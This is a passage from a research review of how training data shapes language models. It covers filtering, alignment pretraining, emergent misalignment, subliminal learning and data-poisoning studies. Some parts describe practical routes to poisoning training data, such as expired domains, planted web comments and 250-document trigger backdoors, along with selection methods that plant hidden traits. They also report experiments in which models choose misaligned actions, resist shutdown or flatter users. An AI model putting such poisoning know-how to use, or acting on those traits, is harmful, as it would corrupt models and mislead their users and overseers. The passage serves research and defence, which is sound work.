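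They measured the effect as a slowdown, the factor by which filtering raises the computing needed to reach a given loss on medical text. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was about 30 for removing documents and over 7,000 for replacing tokens, and both figures grew with model size. The large filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams, and those trained with token filtering gave correct written answers to health questions about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

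Commercial developers use filters of this kind too. According to OpenAI's documentation for its open-weights model, quoted by Fortune (2025), the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies withhold details of their pretraining for competitive reasons and because of copyright concerns.

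### Text about how AI systems behave

A pretrained model can play many characters, including an AI assistant. If much of the model's training text about AI describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, it may predict that the assistant will do the same. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea with four 6.9-billion-parameter models. The baseline was the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, with a new midtraining stage.

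Tice and colleagues measured behavior with 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. In one scenario, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the model's own. For each of 2,671 scenarios, they had other models write thousands of documents, such as news articles and film plots, in which an AI in a similar situation behaves well or badly. They had none written for the other 1,503.

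| Change to the training data | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% added text on AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

A model that chose at random would score 50%, since every question has two options and appears in both orders. Models with hardly any preference could therefore score 45% or 51%, and the added text about bad behavior had no effect on the other questions. This is weak evidence that such text makes a model worse. Random choice can't produce a score of 9%, so there is much stronger evidence that text about good behavior makes a model better. The added documents closely matched the first group of questions, but the score also fell to 6% on questions without any matching documents.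 However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both groups of questions in the same format, so the result doesn't show that the model would behave better in a different kind of situation.

Tice and colleagues call their method upsampling, but they added 5.5 billion tokens of new synthetic text rather than repeating existing documents. It is an open question whether repeating existing stories about well-behaved machines would work as well.

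To test how much of the effect survives, Tice and colleagues gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and then 270,000 preference pairs. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the baseline chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the model trained on the good examples 9%. The gap was therefore 25 percentage points, compared with 36 before post-training, so roughly 70% of it survived, although the prompts before and after were different. The model trained on the bad examples did better than the baseline after post-training. But when they added such examples only towards the end of training, the harm persisted.

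Good examples also worked when they were added only late in training. After post-training, a model given the examples throughout training made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for a model given about a tenth as many, all in the last 1% of training.

With this method, the average score on seven ability tests fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. The model trained on the good examples throughout scored 11 points lower on each of two tests, one of science questions and one of everyday physical reasoning. Tice and colleagues trained only one model per condition, so some of these differences may be chance.

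As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the four-way comparison. The closest test is by Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*. They trained a finished 8-billion-parameter Llama model on about 3,000 synthetic documents that link AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 77% on their 26-question test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on example conversations. The documents contained about 27 times as many relevant tokens as the conversations, so the training data differed in quantity as well as format.

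The advantage disappeared after further training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples. This appears to conflict with Tice and colleagues' result. But Brazilek and Tidmarsh adjusted only a small set of added parameters, using a few million tokens, while Tice and colleagues used hundreds of millions or billions. The amount of text may explain why only Tice and colleagues' effect lasted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh are also inconsistent, since they list as a contribution that the gains survive conventional fine-tuning.

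### Toxic text that made later correction easier

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a case where removing bad examples from the training data would have been a mistake. They trained models with one billion parameters on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text, and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive language. The share of 4chan text ranged from 0% to 25%, and they trained two models at each level.

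The models then continued 3,000 prompts from each of two test sets, and an automatic tool rated the toxicity of the results from 0 to 100. The table gives the scores on one of the sets, Toxigen, before and after several kinds of correction.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good responses | 39.3 | 37.6 |
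| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Steering shifts the model's internal activity, as it writes, away from a direction that corresponds to toxicity. The proposed explanation is that a model trained on little toxic text has no separate internal representation of toxicity. The direction for toxicity would then overlap with those for other concepts, so steering away from it would do little or damage something else. Li and colleagues found some support for this, since simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity detected toxic text slightly more accurately in the model trained with 25% 4chan text.

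The benefit of adding 4chan text depends heavily on the correction used. It was large for steering and preference training, but less than two points for fine-tuning on good responses. With steering, the benefit shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the data, and strong steering made the 10% model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Without any correction, the added text made the model more toxic, so a developer who releases a pretrained model with no post-training would get only the harm.

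Later results are mixed. Tice and colleagues' model trained with the bad examples fits the pattern, since it behaved better than the baseline after post-training, and they cite Li and colleagues' work as a possible explanation. Rathi and Radford found the opposite for medical knowledge, where their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

The results may differ because the goals differ. A model needs specific facts to answer a question about virology, and filtering can keep those facts out. It needs little specialised knowledge to produce insults, and a model trained on clean text still produces them, as the score of 41.4 shows. For preventing insults, the model's ability to recognise what it should avoid may be more useful than filtering. No experiment has yet compared the two goals in the same model.

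### How far the results carry over

The studies differ in what they changed and in how close their tests are to real use.

| Study | Largest model (parameters) | Change to the data | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues | 1 billion (in these tests) | Selection and weight | Loss on correct answers |
| Mohri and colleagues | 7 billion | Selection | Loss on web and synthetic text |
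| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Selection | Factual questions |
| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Selection | Multiple-choice questions |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion | Selection of documents or tokens | Loss, exams, written answers |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Selection, and share of new synthetic text | Choice between two actions |
| Li and colleagues | 1 billion | Share of toxic text | Toxicity of written text |

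Removing documents also raises the weight of those that remain. To replace what they removed, O'Brien and colleagues repeated some of the remaining text, while Chen and colleagues drew from a larger pool. Li and colleagues let the training data grow from 20.1 to 25.7 billion tokens, so their more toxic models also trained for longer.

The knowledge tests are the most realistic, since a model that can't answer a factual question in an exam probably can't answer it for a user either. The scenarios about AI behavior are less realistic, because a model that picks the honest option of two may still act differently in a long task with tools, where nobody lists the options. Tice and colleagues acknowledge this and say their models were not capable enough for such tasks.

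The effect of model size varies between experiments. Rathi and Radford's slowdown grew steadily with model size, which is a reason to expect knowledge filtering to work at least as well in larger models. But their largest model was very small by commercial standards, and Anthropic's modest result is the only published one from a leading developer's own models. Mohri and colleagues' results reversed between 15 million and 330 million parameters, so a developer who had tested only the smaller size would have drawn the wrong conclusion about raw text.

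For the results on AI behavior, the amount of post-training probably matters more than the number of parameters. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, and most of their safety examples dealt with misuse by users rather than deception or power-seeking by the model. Commercial developers post-train for much longer and can target such behavior directly. This training could erase the influence of the pretraining text or build on it, and so far nobody outside these companies has been able to test which.

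## Experiments on data whose effects readers do not foresee

In most of the experiments above, a reader of the data could have guessed the direction of the effect. Models not trained on certain biology papers showed less knowledge of biology, and models trained on stories about well-behaved AIs chose better actions. Some datasets also have side effects, which are changes in behavior outside the subject of the data. Most controlled evidence of side effects comes from fine-tuning, where researchers train a finished model further on a small dataset and compare its answers before and after.

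### Emergent misalignment

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) analysed an effect they had first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models to write code with security holes, then asked them questions unrelated to programming. The models gave harmful or hostile answers in up to 50% of cases. Betley and colleagues named this emergent misalignment and found it in several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

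Someone who read the training examples would probably have predicted only that the model would write more insecure code. A label such as "contains insecure code" would not have been enough to predict the result either, because the effect also depends on what the users in the examples had asked for. According to a referee's summary in the article's *Peer Review File*, the effect did not appear when those users had deliberately requested insecure code. One possible explanation is that a model can play different characters, and secretly giving a user unsafe code fits a malicious character, while supplying it on request fits a helpful one. But according to a Nature Asia press release on the article, it is still unclear how the behavior spreads from one task to others.

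The data doesn't have to contain anything harmful. Some of the same researchers later fine-tuned models on outdated bird names, and the models began to answer as if they were living in the 19th century. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) counts six datasets in that work, with effects such as the persona of a past era or a pro-Israel slant. The old bird names presumably occur mostly in old books, so a model that learns to produce them also becomes more likely to produce other things from those books. Such effects are hard to predict, even when they are easy to explain afterwards. Anthropic, for example, found only after deployment that business-skills data had made Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

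### Subliminal learning

In subliminal learning, readers can't find the source of an effect in the training data even when they know what the effect is. Cloud, Le and colleagues described it in 2025 and published their study in Nature in 2026. They gave a language model, the teacher, a system prompt (standing instructions given before the conversation) saying that it loved owls. The teacher then continued lists of random-looking numbers, and the researchers discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers. They fine-tuned a second copy of the original model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never received the system prompt, yet it named owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did.

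In another version, the teacher was a misaligned model. Its students became misaligned too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations. But not every trait passes to the student. *Measuring subliminal trait transfer with confusion matrices* mentions that a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, passed on a preference for sequoias through numbers but not through code.

The effect is strongest when teacher and student start from the same model. In the original experiments, students with a different base model did not reliably pick up the preference. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o could pass preferences to each other, and Anthropic's post on the study suggests that OpenAI trained both from the same starting parameters.

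A short calculation explains why the starting point matters. Suppose that teacher and student have identical parameters, and that a small amount of training changes the teacher's parameters by Δ. For a given input, the teacher's output changes by about JΔ, where the matrix J describes how each parameter affects the output. If the student takes one small step toward the teacher's new output, with squared error as the loss, its own parameters change by ηJᵀJΔ, where η is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

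Δ · (ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖²

This can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the input's topic. A student with different starting parameters has a different J, and the result doesn't hold. Cloud and colleagues proved a more general theorem, which covers a single small step by the student and a teacher that was changed by training. Most experiments instead change the teacher with a system prompt and train the student for hundreds of steps. The theorem therefore makes the effect plausible but doesn't predict how strong it will be.

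The numbers might also carry some meaning that people overlook. For example, a cat-loving teacher might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, tested this by adding random noise to a model's parameters before using it as both teacher and student. If the effect depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it, but the shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in Google's Gemma and 1.3 times in Meta's Llama. They conclude that accidental quirks of the parameters, which teacher and student share, play a key role, though they do not claim that these are the only cause.

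### The dispute about the fine-tuning method

Changing all the parameters of a model is expensive, so many researchers use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They freeze each weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA

Here α is a scaling constant, B has r columns and A has r rows. The number r, called the rank, limits how many independent directions the correction can have. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

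Nief, Fu and colleagues argued in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026) that the effect exists only because of this shortcut. They trained students on 10,000 number lists at many ranks. The preference for cats was strongest at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Both were weaker at lower and higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters.

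The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student, trained at rank 32 with the default prompt of Alibaba's Qwen model, named wolves in 50.4% of its answers when given that prompt and in 12.9% when given none. Nief and colleagues concluded that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behavior.

They had used the same learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, for all ranks, but low ranks need larger steps. An online reply, *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, pointed this out, and Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) then published a full study, *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, in November. When they tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the effect was strongest at the lowest ranks. They trained students on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher. A rank-1 student named cats in 87% of its answers, compared with 3% for a student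 with all its parameters trained.

Full fine-tuning did pass on the preference when the student had 500,000 different lists. At the higher ranks, repeating 10,000 lists up to 40 times did not substitute for using more varied lists. Feng and colleagues suggest that constraints on training favor simple changes to the model, and that a liking for cats is a simpler change than memorising thousands of numbers. Developers sometimes add penalties that keep a fine-tuned model close to the original. These penalties made the transfer stronger in these experiments, although one might expect them to prevent side effects.

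For each rank, Feng and colleagues reported the result at the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while the student still wrote coherent text, so a developer using ordinary settings might well get a weaker effect. The experiments still show that the effect does not require LoRA. They do not contradict the finding about system prompts, because the students had the same default prompt in training and testing.

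### Preferences that pass through paraphrases

Many developers train assistants on text that another model has rewritten, while few train them on lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) tested whether a model can pass on a preference through paraphrases of ordinary sentences, where the meaning is fixed. They told GPT-4.1 nano to love a certain animal and had it repeatedly paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as how microscopes work. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only those that scored above 0.95 out of 1. They also removed paraphrases with words related to the animal. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases and compared it with a copy trained on paraphrases by a model that had not been given the instruction.

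| Animal | Shift from unrelated sentences | Shift from hostile sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | Not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | Not tested |

For the last column, the teacher had to paraphrase statements that criticized its own favorite, such as that dolphins are vicious bullies. The student's liking for dolphins still increased, by almost as much as with unrelated sentences. Gisler and colleagues checked a sample of the accepted dolphin paraphrases and found that only seven, about 0.3%, had softened or reversed the criticism.

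Only two of the five animals showed a strong effect, and the researchers chose those two for the hostile sentences. Their confidence intervals cover variation between the 50 test questions but not between training runs, so another run could give noticeably different numbers. They also had no human readers check the paraphrases, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would notice anything unusual in them. In a related method, phantom transfer, a teacher model with a preference answers everyday instructions. Its effects pass between different model families even after filtering, but Feng and colleagues cite follow-up work in which people and language models could often identify the preference from the data.

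### Changing behavior by selection alone

A model can also influence another without writing any of the training text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026), a judge model with a favorite animal picked the better of a neutral student model's number lists, and training the student on those choices passed on the preference.

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, went further with a method called logit-linear selection, which they published in February 2026. It leaves the text and the labels of an existing preference dataset unchanged and only chooses which examples to keep. Each example has a prompt p, a preferred response r⁺ and a rejected response r⁻. The researchers describe the trait they want in a system prompt s, such as one about loving elephants. A language model then provides the probabilities for a score:

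score = [log P(r⁺ | p, s) − log P(r⁻ | p, s)] − [log P(r⁺ | p) − log P(r⁻ | p)]

The first bracket measures how strongly the model favors the preferred response with the system prompt, and the second measures the same without it. The score is the amount by which the stated trait raises that preference. Suppose the preferred response is 2 times as probable as the rejected one without the system prompt and 2.2 times as probable with it. The score is log 2.2 − log 2, or about 0.095. A pair can have this score even if both responses are about household budgets and never mention an animal.

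Almost any example has a slightly positive or negative score for almost any trait. In a random sample, these scores tend to cancel, but if a researcher keeps only examples with high scores, they add up. Suppose each of 10,000 examples pushes the model 0.05 units toward the trait and one unit in another, random direction. The pushes toward the trait add up to 500 units, while the random ones mostly cancel and leave about √10,000, or 100 units.

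The theory behind this assumes that a simple product can approximate a model's log probabilities:

log P(r | p, s) ≈ ⟨φ(s), ψ(p, r)⟩

The function φ turns a system prompt into a list of perhaps 10,000 numbers, and ψ does the same for a prompt together with its response. The angle brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Earlier measurements on several language models support the approximation. A system prompt s then corresponds to a direction, which is φ(s) minus the value of φ without a system prompt, and the score measures how far an example points in that direction.

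Aden-Ali and colleagues derived a guarantee from this and some further assumptions. Shetty (2026) presents it informally in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. It says that after training on the selected examples, the student's probabilities without any system prompt shift in a direction similar to how the system prompt would have shifted them. The guarantee concerns a correlation between these shifts, so it doesn't establish how often the student will talk about elephants.

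The researchers used Ai2's Olmo 2 model with 7 billion parameters to score Tulu 2.5, a standard dataset for training helpful assistants. They kept the highest-scoring tenth, removed every example that mentioned the target animal, and trained a student model on the remaining examples. They then asked the student ten general-knowledge questions, 100 times each, and counted the answers that mentioned the animal. In an answer about household budgets, one student used the phrase "the elephant in the bushes" for large unexpected bills. In other tests, students trained only on English examples answered in another language, or took on a hostile persona.

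If different models have a similar ψ, examples selected using one model should also affect others. Aden-Ali and colleagues found that the effects transferred to other model families, unlike most results with number lists. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, confirmed this with a different trait. They used a small Olmo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 preference pairs that favored flattery. After training on the selected pairs, five student models, including versions of Llama and Qwen, were more sycophantic than after training on randomly chosen pairs.

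The method has limits. When Feng and colleagues used a weak penalty for moving away from the original model, their student models barely acquired the trait. Ye and colleagues' version for ordinary prompts and responses, without rejected alternatives, worked for only four of eight behaviors. Removing examples that name the animal may also leave subtler hints, so the selected text may contain more clues than a list of numbers would.

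Even so, this is the clearest evidence that selection by itself can give a model a behavior, even when every example is genuine and keeps its original wording and label. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, lecture notes on the method, Syla and Li (2026) conclude that an auditor has to consider the combined effect of a dataset's examples, since single examples can look harmless.

### How well people can predict side effects

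Before November 2026, researchers knew of fewer than 100 datasets with surprising side effects. Ye and colleagues automated the search for them. They defined such a dataset as one that looks like ordinary post-training data but makes a model show a behavior more often, an effect readers do not expect. Their programs proposed datasets of about 150 prompts and responses, fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters on each, and measured the change in behavior. Other language models judged how natural and how surprising the datasets were.

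The search produced 9,119 candidates, and 6,575 of them passed a second check by a stronger judge. They cover eight behaviors, including a 19th-century persona, displays of distress and resistance to being shut down. One dataset consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, and language models rate it as natural as real training data. A model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

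Ye and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and choose which of the eight behaviors each one would cause. They excluded four who failed an attention check. The other 21 made 168 predictions about 64 datasets and spent a median of 2.6 minutes on each. They saw ten examples of each dataset at first and could open all 150.

| What counts as correct | Random guessing | Researchers | GPT-5.6 Sol |
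|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the behaviors that the dataset causes | 50% | 63% | 86% |
| Only the behavior that the search aimed for | 12.5% | 21% | 57% |

Ye and colleagues had planned to use the stricter measure, but they made the more generous one their main measure after the study, when they found that most of the datasets cause several of the eight behaviors. The more generous measure overstates the language model's ability. When GPT-5.6 Sol missed the intended behavior, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets in the study cause. Someone who gave that answer every time would have scored about 67% on this measure, more than the researchers did. But repeating one answer doesn't work on the stricter measure, and the model still did far better than the researchers on it.

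The search favored datasets whose effects are hard to predict, so the 63% is not an estimate of how well experts would do with ordinary training data, and the collection doesn't show how often side effects arise by accident. Many of the effects are small, and some did not reappear when Ye and colleagues trained on the same dataset again.

These effects often occur in more than one small model, though. Of the 6,575 datasets, 72% raised the same behavior in all five other models that the team tested, which had up to 14 billion parameters. The figure was 53% for datasets whose intended effect none of three language models had predicted. Reading ten or even 150 examples is evidently a weak test of what a dataset will do. People can also read only a small part of a developer's post-training data, which can contain millions of examples.

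### Recovering a description of the trait

Hu and colleagues developed a method, SALVE, that tries to put a hidden trait into words. It builds on the fact that in the usual experiment a system prompt caused the trait. Suppose that a model with system prompt s* wrote the responses in a dataset. The average loss of the same model on this data with some other system prompt s is

loss(s) = constant + D(s* ‖ s)

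The term D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the responses differ between the two prompts. It is zero if they are the same and positive otherwise. In theory, therefore, no system prompt explains the data better than the original, and one could find the original by searching for the prompt with the lowest loss.

There are too many possible prompts to try them all, so SALVE first finds a list of vectors that lowers the loss when used in place of a system prompt. It then asks the model to state its system prompt in words, builds the answer sentence by sentence, and keeps the versions with the lowest loss on the data.

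The recovered prompt named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs on number lists from teacher models with a preference for cats, dogs, eagles or owls. An older method that also asks the model to describe the vectors found the right animal in 17. Five other search methods never did, even though the researchers tried two of them in a second variant. Most of these methods produced gibberish or bland instructions about number puzzles.

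SALVE often recovered the trait even from data that had no visible effect on the student. Two Llama models barely changed after training on the number lists in the usual way. When Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the system prompt during training and testing, the same models picked up the preference. Data that doesn't visibly change a developer's test model may therefore still be harmful in another training run.

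The method also worked on the preference pairs that Hu and colleagues had selected for flattery. For randomly chosen pairs, the recovered prompts were almost always generic. One prompt recovered from the flattery pairs included the sentence "I will only compliment you", followed by a stray remark about carbohydrates. Such invented details are one weakness of the method. Another is that a single prompt may describe only the strongest effect of a dataset. Hu and colleagues tested the method only on data that someone had built to have a hidden effect, so it is unknown whether it would raise many false alarms on a commercial developer's data.

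### What a description of the content omits

A developer could describe the data in any of these experiments accurately and still leave out the detail that changed the result.

| Experiment | Accurate description of the content | Detail that changed the result |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Code with security holes | Whether the users had asked for insecure code |
| Number lists | Random-looking numbers | The model that wrote them and its instructions |
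| Paraphrases | Criticism of dolphins | The instructions to the model that paraphrased it |
| Logit-linear selection | Preference pairs from a public dataset | The rule for choosing the pairs |
| Tests of LoRA | Number lists from a cat-loving teacher | The training method (87% or 3%) |

To be useful for predicting side effects, documentation of synthetic text would need to include at least the exact model that wrote or rewrote it, the system prompt, and whether the student starts from the same model. Gisler and colleagues suggest testing the model that generates the data for unwanted traits, which is possible only if someone has recorded which model it was.

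For selected data, a reader would need the selection rule, any model used to score the examples, and the pool they came from. The description "25,000 pairs from Tulu 2.5" fits both Hu and colleagues' flattery dataset and a random sample of the same size. With the full pool, an auditor could compare the examples the developer kept with those it discarded, or train a second model on a random sample and look for differences.

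Even a complete record of this kind would not let people reliably predict the effects, since the researchers in Ye and colleagues' study could not do so with the data itself. But unlike a summary of topics and sources, it would let others repeat the selection and the training, or run a method like SALVE if they also have the data.

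## Experiments on deliberate tampering

In the experiments on side effects, the researchers chose all the fine-tuning data themselves. An outsider who wants to change a commercial model has to get altered text into its training data, and that text then has to affect a model that also learns from trillions of other tokens. Most studies test only one of these steps, and studies of different steps often use different kinds of text, so their separate successes do not show that a complete attack would work.

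### Whether altered text gets in

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early work on the first step. Some image datasets are lists of web addresses, so whoever controls an address controls what later users download from it. According to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an attacker could have poisoned 0.01% of either of two such datasets for about $60 by buying expired domains.

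Carlini and colleagues also estimated that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) estimated that those tokens would make up about 0.27% of Ai2's Dolma corpus. The share would be far lower in the newer Olmo 3 pool. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up about 0.04% of its tokens, and 6.5% of that is less than 0.003%.

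Graf and colleagues therefore looked at comment sections across the whole web. They also followed the planted text through extraction and filtering, which the earlier work had not done. Their estimate is a product of three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(text is extracted) × P(page passes the filters)

= 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

- The first factor comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl collection, 3.4% of which had a comment system.
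- The second is the share of planted comments that text extraction kept. These comments averaged 37.5 words.
- The third combines three filters. The rule-based filters kept 28.8% of the pages, the language filter kept 40.4% of those, and the quality cut kept 47.1% of the rest. Removing duplicates made no difference.

The first factor is probably too high. In a larger count by the same team, at most 23% of the pages with comments let people post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the estimate would fall to about 0.03%. Some sites also block automated posts in ways that are not visible in a saved copy of the page. The third factor applies only to Ai2's pipeline, and commercial developers may filter more or less strictly.

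Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages, the second is a share of the documents left after filtering, and nobody could attempt to post on every page in the crawl. It still supports their broader point that comment sections expose more of the training data to outsiders than Wikipedia does.

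Automatically placed advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but the team found that they weren't a workable way to tamper with training data. Among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages, the team found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty, because the advertisement loads only when a browser runs the page's code, which Common Crawl's program doesn't do. The team then opened 10,000 of the pages in a real browser. Most advertisements loaded in separate frames, which kept their content out of the page's own text. About 6% of the slots contained text, but none of it came from an advertiser.

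Many developers also have a language model rewrite web text before they train on it. Graf and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o mini and four kinds of planted text:

| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived rewriting |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A repetition of earlier text after a trigger | 1.0% |
| A trigger phrase meant to unlock harmful answers | 6.7% |
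| A claim that one company or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting training data changes its wording but keeps its meaning. This gives a developer some protection against backdoors, which depend on an exact phrase that rewriting tends to destroy, but much less against slanted claims, which tend to survive.

Ordinary filters are a weak defence here because they score whole pages, so a bad comment can evidently pass if the article is good. Pages with planted comments passed 5.5% of the time and pages with their original comments 7.2%, a difference Graf and colleagues do not regard as significant. They suggest that developers remove comments or filter them separately, treat pages with open comment forms as riskier, and compare successive copies of a page to find text added between crawls. The last two measures would require developers to record where each passage came from, and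 most pipelines discard that information when they turn a page into plain text.

All of these tests used saved copies of pages or the team's own test sites, but Zhang and colleagues searched real crawls for text from tools that some website owners use against AI developers. One kind of tool, a tarpit, traps a crawler in an endless series of generated pages, mainly to waste its time. Another kind feeds the crawler text and code with deliberate mistakes. They looked for the output of three web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit and found 564 distinct documents in Common Crawl. One page from a tarpit called Nepenthes had also reached FineWeb, a dataset that developers use for pretraining.

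Three members of the team read 322 samples from the tool that makes deliberate mistakes and found at least one error in 68% of them. A public filtering pipeline for code kept nearly as large a share of the tool's programs as of real ones. Language models were not a good substitute for the human readers. Six models' agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.16 to 0.57.

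Altered text does get into public datasets, but 564 documents are a tiny fraction of a crawl with billions of pages. Separate experiments have tested whether a model would learn anything from so few.

### How many documents it takes

Researchers used to assume that an attacker must control a certain percentage of the training data to poison a model. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024), for example, gave the attacker control of 0.1%. That would make large models fairly safe, because 0.1% of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

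Souly and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested the assumption in October 2025. They trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on 6 to 260 billion tokens each. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's training data and ran every combination three times with different random seeds.

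The researchers deliberately chose a harmless backdoor, which was meant to make the model produce gibberish when a prompt contained a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. They chose it partly because they could measure its effect in a pretrained model without fine-tuning. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token, or roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. If the trigger raises perplexity by more than 50, the text is noticeably garbled.

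The backdoor did not work reliably in any model trained on 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 at the end of training. The 13-billion-parameter models were not visibly better protected than the smallest ones, although they had trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

A fixed share and a fixed count lead to very different estimates of the risk. The poisoned documents had 1,680 tokens on average, so the two measures convert as follows for models trained on 20 tokens per parameter:

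| Parameters | Training tokens | Documents in a 0.1% share | 250 documents as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 23,800 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,300 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 154,800 | 0.00016% |

If an attack's success depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker would need about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. The attacker needs the same number for both if success depends on the number of poisoned documents, and the larger training set gives outsiders more places to add text because it draws on more sources.

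Belenki and colleagues' theorem about mixtures offers a likely explanation. Clean documents don't contain the trigger, so in theory they don't affect what the model predicts after it, and adding more of them does little to dilute the poisoned ones. Souly and colleagues mention another possible reason, that larger models learn more from each example.

The researchers got similar results in other settings. They continued training a public model with 6.9 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made it switch from English to German. Runs with poisoning rates between 0.1% and 5% reached about the same success rate once the model had read the same number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned a Llama model and GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered most, even when the clean data in the Llama runs increased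 from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

None of these backdoors had to compete with ordinary text about the same subject. A planted preference does. Graf and colleagues trained models to favor one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, and ordinary web text mentions both companies all the time. They set the poison as a share of tokens, but because larger models trained on more tokens, their figures also allow a rough comparison by count:

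| Parameters | Share of tokens | Planted tokens | Shift toward the planted preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | +9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | +11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | +18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | +17.6 points |

The two rows in each pair have nearly the same count and nearly the same effect, although their shares differ by a factor of ten. This suggests that the count matters for preferences too. But the experiment was not designed to test this, and each planted set consisted of only 40 short texts repeated many times. The shift also never went much above 20 points at any dose, so the lower two rows may agree only because both are near that ceiling.

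The 250-document result can be combined only loosely with the inclusion estimate. At 0.13% per attempt, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 of them into the data, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. But the 250 documents were roughly 30 times as long as the planted comments and consisted largely of gibberish, which rewriting removed almost completely. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data without filtering.

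The finding may not extend to the largest models either. Olmo 3 trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, about 21 times as many as the largest model in this experiment. In its summary of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for still larger models or for more complex behavior, such as writing insecure code, which earlier researchers found harder to plant. It adds that attackers were already limited mainly by access to the training data, and much less by how many documents they could write.

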